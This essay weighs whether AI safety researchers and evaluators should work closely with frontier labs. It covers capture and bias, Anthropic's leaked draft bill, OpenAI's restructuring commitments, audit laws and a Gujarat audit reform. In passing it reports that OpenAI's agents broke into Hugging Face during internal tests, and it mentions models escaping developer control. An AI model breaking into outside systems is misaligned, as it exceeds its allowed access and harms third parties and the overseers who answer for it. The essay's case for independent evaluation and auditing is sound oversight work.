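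In AI, researchers have counted ties to companies but have no comparable measure of their effect. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, and the share was similar among those who worked on AI ethics. The Abdallas did not test whether the funded professors reached more favourable conclusions about the companies.

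These figures don't apply directly to frontier labs. A drug company almost always wants its product to look safe and effective, but a lab can benefit from a frightening test result because it shows how powerful the lab's model is. Safety researchers, many of whom were worried before they joined, also build their reputations by finding dangers. Estimating catastrophic risk is more like reviewing the evidence on passive smoking than running a drug trial, because there is no agreed measure and the expert has to weigh mixed evidence. That similarity would suggest a large bias. But tobacco companies sought out authors who already agreed with them, while METR takes no money from the labs it assesses.

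Even a moderate bias toward a lab should make an evaluator's reassurances less convincing and its warnings more so. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all new models have a serious hidden fault. An independent evaluator clears 90% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones, while an evaluator with ties to the lab clears 95% and 40%. If the independent evaluator clears a model, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If the evaluator with ties clears it, the chance rises only to 70%. But if the evaluator with ties reports a fault, the chance that the model is faulty is 92%, compared with 89% if the independent evaluator reports one.

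### Lending legitimacy

An unbiased evaluator could still make a lab look better than it deserves. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries randomly named a drug company as the funder, the US National Institutes of Health, or no funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the institutes had (odds ratio 0.52), although the trials were otherwise equally good. A lab probably gains similar credibility when it can attach an independent name to its safety claims.

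The credibility a lab gains by hiring a respected researcher is harmless if she makes the lab safer and people trust it more for that reason. It does harm when trust rises by more than the improvement warrants, as when the lab advertises that it hired her but ignores her recommendations.

Recruitment is the best-documented channel, because Anthropic's chief executive has described it himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it is a real benefit if it works as he says. But a good reputation also attracts engineers who make the models more capable. The safety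 community helped to create that reputation when Anthropic began in 2021, because prominent members encouraged engineers to apply and wealthy supporters invested.

Officials' trust is harder to trace. Anthropic has long argued that a leading lab gains influence in Washington and can use it to push for adequate rules, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Trusted advisers help a lab gain that influence, but those who reassure one administration may irritate the next. In May 2025, White House officials complained that Anthropic had hired several former members of the Biden administration, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reports (Albergotti, 2025).

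A public reputation for safety is worth money to a lab. Anthropic's prospectus warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Close ties to labs can also make the safety community's warnings less credible. After the 2023 crisis, one member of that community reported that ordinary people on social media were baffled that people who believed AI might kill everyone worked for the companies building it.

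### The charges against Anthropic

The safety community has trusted Anthropic more than any other lab, so misplaced trust in Anthropic would do the most damage. In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published a long list of accusations against the company's leaders. His central claim is that they reassured people in private and then did something else.

The best example is the belief that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones, so as not to speed up the race. Moskovitz believed this, and so did a writer who had discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. Samin says that Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic, had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

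Nobody has produced a written promise, and the employees at the happy hour remembered hearing about a strategy rather than a commitment. Amodei may have changed his mind, or his listeners may have heard what they hoped to hear. But three well-informed people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Even if Amodei never promised anything, he probably left them with an impression that he could have corrected and didn't. Anyone deciding whether to join or fund the company based on a private conversation with him should take that into account.

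Samin also points to a March 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it should act as though AI might prove extremely hard to control until it had good evidence otherwise. If AI did prove that hard to control, the company would sound the alarm. Samin asks what evidence would persuade Anthropic of this, and finds no answer. Amodei repeated the promise in his November 2026 essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what would trigger it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause a few months after Samin wrote, which makes his question look more reasonable.

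His charge that Anthropic consistently opposes strong regulation is less convincing. He is right that it sought to weaken SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have let the state act against a lab before any harm occurred, and that it criticised New York's RAISE Act. But it also lobbied Congress in 2025 against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI, as Albergotti reported. That September it backed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. Anthropic's record up to then suggests that it supports disclosure but is wary of giving governments the power to stop it.

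### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Besides the limits that Wiblin criticised, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

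Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", more than other labs had offered, and better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. But it gave the government far less power than the Act did to write safety rules or shut a model down in an emergency, and it did not require evaluators to have a licence. Without licences, he warned, evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. thezvi quotes both in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

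The draft also seemed to break Anthropic's word. In June the company had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October that the draft bill put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from Californian law, and that courts should be able to act quickly but the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also noted that the draft let a court stop a lab's internal use of a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, acknowledged that this was a big improvement on earlier rules,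 but pointed out that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the thresholds.

Anthropic had good reason to fear federal power. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak. Piper, who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Wiblin thought the fear was legitimate but saw it as a reason to leave power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general petition the same court. The draft did neither, and a company's ordinary dislike of being stopped explains that better than distrust of Trump alone.

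Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and find ways to prevent labs from shopping for lenient evaluators. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the problem to communication. His essay of 30 November, six weeks after the leak, set out principles noticeably stronger than the draft's.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
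|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that a catastrophe is imminent | Authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable or safeguards fall short |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Federal law sets a minimum, and states can go further in many areas |
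| Evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Government agencies or approved third parties test models, and embedded evaluators get employee-like access |

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes these principles, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that a lab that followed the new rules could still be sued for harm. It is unclear whether the "many areas" include Wiblin's main concern, a state's power to halt training. Principles in an essay commit a company to much less than a clause in a bill does. Still, Anthropic changed its position considerably in six weeks, and the criticism was very probably one reason.

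### Did support for Anthropic delay criticism?

The reaction to the draft bill suggests that the safety community can criticise Anthropic quickly once it knows the facts. Calvin, Bullock and others read the text and objected within days. Any delay came from the secrecy, because Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional offices since September at the latest. Ties to the company did not give the public an earlier warning. Friendly insiders may not have seen the draft, may not have objected to it, or may have objected only in private.

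Anthropic's private assurances about the frontier are better evidence of delayed disclosure. The writer who talked to Amodei in October 2022 disclosed the conversation only after Moskovitz had described his own. There was no breach to report until Claude 3 Opus came out, so keeping quiet at first did little harm. But if more people had known in 2022 what Anthropic was telling investors, they could have asked the company to put its assurances in writing before relying on them.

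Comparing how people treat different labs is harder. OpenAI's exit agreements became a national scandal within days, while discussion of Anthropic's severance terms mostly stayed on online forums. But OpenAI's terms were much harsher and covered far more people, so the difference may not reflect favouritism towards Anthropic. A fair comparison would need several pairs of similar acts by different labs, with the dates when community members first learned of each act and when someone first objected publicly. If Anthropic's supporters consistently took longer to object to its acts than to those of its rivals, that would be good evidence that their support delayed criticism.

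An experiment could settle part of the question sooner. Someone could give safety researchers a little-known policy proposal, such as the draft bill before Politico published it, and tell them at random that it came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. If they rated it higher when told it came from Anthropic, the difference would show how much benefit of the doubt the company gets. If the difference was larger among people with friends at Anthropic or shares in it, that would suggest the ties contribute to it, though people who admire a company are also more likely to befriend its staff.

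## Can outside pressure or stricter terms replace close ties?

A safety researcher who worries that close ties to the labs would bias her can stay outside and put pressure on them through courts, legislatures and the press. She can also work with them on terms that make capture less likely. She gives up something either way, but she loses less if she can get more of the benefits of a close tie by other means.

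### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Leaving ends her complicity and may signal to the organisation that something is wrong. Speaking up is often harder and more stressful.

Hirschman wondered why Nigeria's state railway gave poor service even though trucks competed with it. He concluded that competition had made the problem worse. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its loudest critics, and public money made up for the missing fares. A lab is in much the same position if its most worried staff leave while investors keep funding it.

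The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions. Coxon did both when he resigned from Anthropic. Most people who turn down a job at a lab say nothing, so the lab never learns why they refused.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model of investors in polluting companies. Each company can stay dirty or pay to become clean. Some investors are partly altruistic, meaning they give other people's welfare a fraction of the weight they give their own.

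Suppose cleaning up one company costs 50 and prevents 100 of damage, and every investor gives other people's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own. If the shareholders vote, the clean-up passes, because each investor owns so little of the company that her own loss is negligible, while she values the world's net gain of 50 at 5. Selling her shares in protest does much less, because selfish investors buy them at a slight discount. In the model, nobody sells unless the most altruistic investor's weight on others, multiplied by the damage, is at least three quarters of the clean-up cost. In this example, that weight would have to be at least 0.375, nearly four times the 0.1 these investors have.

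Voting gives the best result for society whenever most investors care even slightly about others. If most are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling does at least as well. Selling can also do harm by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

Several of this argument's assumptions fit AI labs badly, which weakens the case for staying close to them. Broccardo and colleagues define voice as a binding vote in which the majority wins, and they acknowledge that it cannot work where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote, and OpenAI's Foundation appoints the company's directors. Employees, advisers and evaluators have no vote. The result therefore supports taking a board seat more than taking a job, and even then only if most of the directors care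 about the company's effect on society.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how much damage a company does, but at a lab, people disagree mostly about that. Directors who all care about humanity will still vote to release a dangerous AI system if they think it is safe, and they get much of their information from executives who want to release it.

Refusing to work for a company is also a form of exit. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by workers resembles one by consumers, but is more likely to succeed when the company needs highly qualified people who are hard to replace. If a single employer dominates the market, a large enough group of boycotters can force it to change without losing anything themselves. Leading AI researchers are scarce, but no single lab dominates the market for them. A researcher who refuses to work for OpenAI can go to Anthropic, as Leike did, which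 hurts OpenAI without slowing the industry.

Broccardo and colleagues assume that people's values stay fixed, which is the assumption that matters most for the AI safety community. They call it the biggest limitation of their analysis, because exit can change minds. The press covers a shareholder vote twice at most, but it covers an exit campaign each time somebody famous joins. A determined minority may therefore achieve more by leaving than by voting. Coxon's resignation had this kind of effect, though a campaign for a bad cause can attract just as much attention.

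Exit also works better when others can verify it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes its holdings, so anyone can check that it has sold a company's shares, whereas a private investor's claim to have sold is hard to confirm. If METR ended its work with a lab, officials and journalists would notice, but a graduate student who ignored a recruiter's email would have almost no effect beyond leaving the job unfilled.

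In 2024, *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* argued that safety researchers could no longer improve OpenAI from the inside and should build pressure from outside. It predicted that OpenAI, which was expected to lose $5 billion that year, would fail if its critics worked together to stop its harmful activities or make it liable for them. The company has grown enormously since. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake alone was worth nearly $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. But the essay's suggestion to complain to state attorneys general turned out to be good advice.

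### What the attorneys general won from OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have left its nonprofit as a minority shareholder, with money to give away but no control over the company. OpenAI was a Delaware charity with assets in California, so both states' attorneys general could object. Advocacy groups, academics and former employees urged them to. In October 2025 the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in exchange for 20 commitments.

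The most important ones gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee its powers and made the company's directors consider only the mission on safety questions. Others were meant to let someone check on OpenAI later:

- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
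- OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission.
- California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

OpenAI also kept its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to explain how it would keep this promise.

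The public also lost a great deal. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which were to end once OpenAI built human-level AI, now last until 2032. One lawyer in the campaign thought the deal was far better than the December proposal, but a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI had promised at its founding.

The campaigners needed very little inside access for this victory because they relied on charity law and OpenAI's public promises. Former insiders also helped. In April 2025, twelve ex-employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Because they had once accepted jobs at OpenAI, they could describe what it had told recruits. But the campaign would probably have had a strong case without them.

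Checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises is much harder from outside. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments. It could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five, including the committee's power to delay models, which it confirmed from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. It presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight more because nothing suggested otherwise. It suspected violations of three: considering only the mission on safety questions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. Of the other four, it judged one partly met, one unclear and two not yet due.

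These are campaigners' judgements, and the attorneys general may know more from their private meetings. But a director could settle several of the open questions by asking, for example, whether the safety committee has any staff and what its contract with the company covers.

The attorneys general also needed someone willing to take the seats they protected. They required a second Foundation-only director, which created the opening that Christiano appears to have filled. If every qualified safety researcher had refused the seat on principle, it would have gone to someone less able to use it.

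### Access that a lab cannot withdraw

A law can require a lab to keep giving outsiders access after it would prefer to stop, which a voluntary agreement cannot. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but does not require them to use any. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits.

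In 2026 Illinois and California both legislated on outside audits. An audit law depends less on a lab's goodwill than METR's agreements do, but it still needs auditors who know what to look for. The people best prepared to audit labs learned how largely through voluntary work with them. METR knows which monitoring records to request because companies have shown it such records. A state could train auditors from scratch, but they would miss things for the first few years, when rapid progress may make mistakes most harmful.

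The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

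These powers don't depend on close ties with a lab, but they came too late to help with the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. They also apply to models that a company places on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they apply to tests of a model that nobody outside the lab can use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of that kind.

Europe relied on the labs' expertise more than on secret information. Independent experts, many of them academics, drafted the code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The experts consulted the companies, and the code's safety chapter builds on frameworks that labs had adopted after ARC Evals worked with Anthropic.

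The code generally expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but it exempts a company that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If METR, Apollo Research and similar groups all refused to work with labs, companies could claim this exemption more easily. Evaluators who withdraw from a lab's voluntary programme should therefore make clear that they remain available for assessments the law requires.

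Government testing institutes have advantages that nonprofits lack, including public funding and access to classified information about threats, but they depend on insiders most of all. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several leading models before their release, but British law gives it no right of access, so it relies on labs to cooperate voluntarily. Among its early leaders, Jade Leung came from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Refusing all contact with labs would have deprived the institute of the models it tests and some of its best staff.

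Outsiders have been good at changing the rules labs work under but much worse at finding out what happens inside them. The Musk trial and California's lawsuit against OpenAI can force the release of internal records, but usually long after the events they describe. The new audit laws and European regulatory powers could help outsiders learn more if the officials using them are competent and determined. Much also depends on who chooses and pays the auditors.

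### How Gujarat fixed its pollution audits

Compulsory audits can be nearly worthless even under strict rules, as they were in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the court's rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

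But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The researchers sent other people to repeat the measurements and found that 29% of audits under the existing system had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

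The reform that cut false reports of compliance by about 80% assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

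Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This matters for people who trust an AI evaluator because they know and admire its staff, since the terms of the work changed what the same auditors reported.

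The researchers couldn't separate the effects of these changes, though non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They expected the changes to support one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements would do little if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditors. The experiment is good evidence for random assignment and central payment combined with checks, but it doesn't show that either would work alone.

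### Which terms would limit capture at a lab?

Labs don't pay METR, but they can still influence what it writes. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Working unpaid also makes an evaluator depend on donors, who may soon include Anthropic's staff. Under Gujarat's reform, auditors received more money, but it no longer came from the plants they audited.

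A pooled fund could do the same for AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this would raise $10 million to $50 million a year from each company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the evaluators. Their model is TÜV, a German inspection system that began when more than 20 business owners formed an association after a steam boiler exploded in 1865.

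The comparison with boilers is only partly encouraging. A factory owner whose boiler explodes loses his own factory, so he has a strong reason to pay for a strict inspector, whereas most of the damage from a runaway AI system would fall on other people. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that ordinary insurance may not work for harm on this scale, and want laws that make developers liable for it.

Their fund would also be small next to what labs can spend. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. That averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimated. A lab could pay into the fund and still buy most of its assessments from a friendlier firm. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only assessments that the fund had assigned.

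Randomly assigning groups to labs is harder when few groups can do the work. With four qualified groups, a lab would still have a one-in-four chance of getting its favourite, but it could no longer reward leniency with another contract. Random rechecks may be easier to copy. A second team could reread a random fifth of the transcripts and check whether it finds the same misbehaviour. If the first team had wrongly cleared five transcripts, the second would have about a 67% chance of drawing at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

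Publication rights matter because without them a lab can soften even a report it didn't pay for. Gujarat's auditors had to use a standard format and submit their findings to the regulator as well as the plant. An AI evaluator could send its full report to the lab and a regulator on the same day, and let the lab request redactions only in the public version. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI comes close to this arrangement, since the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so a public authority would be a better recipient.

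Koivula and Tlaie also point out that evaluators who used to work at a lab may still own shares in it that they cannot yet sell. They should not assess that lab, and probably not its rivals either, since a former Anthropic employee with Anthropic shares could profit from a damaging report on OpenAI. Another risk is that evaluators later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A ban on such moves for a year or two would help, though some good researchers might then avoid evaluation work. For a lab's own safety staff, equal pay in cash removes the same conflict without pushing them into capabilities work.

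Fixed terms would stop an evaluator from becoming too attached to one lab. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation, which the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation did little by itself in Gujarat, where a plant had to change auditors after three years but still chose the next one, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work. Frequent rotation also makes it harder to compare results over time, and labs fear that people who move between them will carry secrets. A reasonable compromise for evaluators would be a term of two or three years, with someone other than the lab choosing the successor. The same rule would help with board seats. Open Philanthropy's agreement with OpenAI had a fixed term but gave the funder no right to name the next director.

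Anyone forming close ties with a lab can also write down in advance what would make them leave, and should choose conditions that other people can check. An evaluator that promises to leave "if OpenAI stops caring about safety" has committed to nothing, because it can always find some sign that OpenAI still cares. It would be better to promise to leave and publish its reasons if, by a certain date, the lab has refused to provide more than two of the sets of records listed in their agreement. An employee could give her conditions to a friend outside the industry and ask him to raise them with her every six months.

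When a funder sets a date to review its relationship with a lab, someone else should enforce it. Open Philanthropy, for example, promised a deeper review of its grant to OpenAI after three years and seems never to have published one. People who have spent years building a relationship are badly placed to decide that it has failed, and may keep finding reasons to wait.

Employees and evaluators also need a way to report pressure. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A written right to publish does little to help evaluators if the employees who could point them to the right records are afraid of losing their jobs.

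### When does withdrawal pay?

Suppose a close tie does 10 units of good and 3 units of harm, and that outsiders could recover 60% of the good through lawsuits, legislation and public research. Withdrawing then costs 1 unit:

(10 − 6) − 3 = 1

If outsiders could recover 80% of the benefit, the net loss from withdrawing would be (10 − 8) − 3 = −1, which is a gain of 1 unit. The two choices are equal at 70%. In general, withdrawing is better when outsiders can recover more than 1 − H/B of the benefit, where H is the harm and B is the benefit.

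Stricter terms raise that threshold. If fixed terms, publication rights and independent funding cut the harm from 3 units to 1, outsiders would have to recover more than 90% of the benefit for withdrawal to be the better choice. But the lab might reject such terms, so insisting on them risks losing the tie. If outsiders could recover 60%, the tie would be worth 1 unit on the existing terms and 3 on the strict ones. Someone prepared to leave if the lab refuses should then insist on the strict terms if she thinks the lab has more than a one-in-three chance of agreeing. If outsiders could recover 80%, the existing terms would be worse than having no tie, so she should insist however unlikely the lab is to agree.

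The numbers that most affect the cost of withdrawal deserve the most investigation. In the 60% case, changing the outsiders' share by 10 percentage points changes the cost by 1 unit, and so does changing the harm by 1 unit. Changing the benefit by 1 unit changes the cost by only 0.4 units, because outsiders would recover the rest. If they could recover only 20%, the cost would change by 0.8 units.

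| Kind of tie | The estimate that matters most | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | How much good the seat does | Whether directors have changed decisions that executives cared about, and whether they get honest information |
| Advisory role | The harm from lending legitimacy | Whether the lab publicises its advisers and how often it takes their advice |
| Partnership with access | How much outsiders could learn anyway | Whether a regulator or another evaluator could get the same records and publish as much |
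| Safety job | How good the replacement would be | Who else is likely to take the job, and whether the lab listens to the people it hires |
| Capabilities job | The harm from speeding up the lab | How much faster the lab would move with her than with the next candidate |

Outsiders can do little to replace a board member's vote, so the value of a board seat depends almost entirely on whether that vote has any effect. OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests that it may fail in a confrontation, while Kolter's two delays suggest that it can work on smaller matters. An adviser's input is easier to replace, since she can usually publish her ideas. She should decline the role if the lab mostly wants to use her name.

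Stronger audit powers could soon change whether evaluators should work inside labs. Suppose a partnership again brings 10 units of benefit and 3 of harm, and outsiders can recover only 40% of what an embedded evaluator learns. Refusing the partnership then does 3 units less net good than accepting it. If audit laws and European regulators' powers raised the share to 75%, refusing would do half a unit more. An evaluator could therefore be right to work inside OpenAI in 2026 and right to leave in 2028, even if OpenAI had not changed. But evaluators should not count on those powers until regulators have used them to get internal records and have staff who can understand those records.
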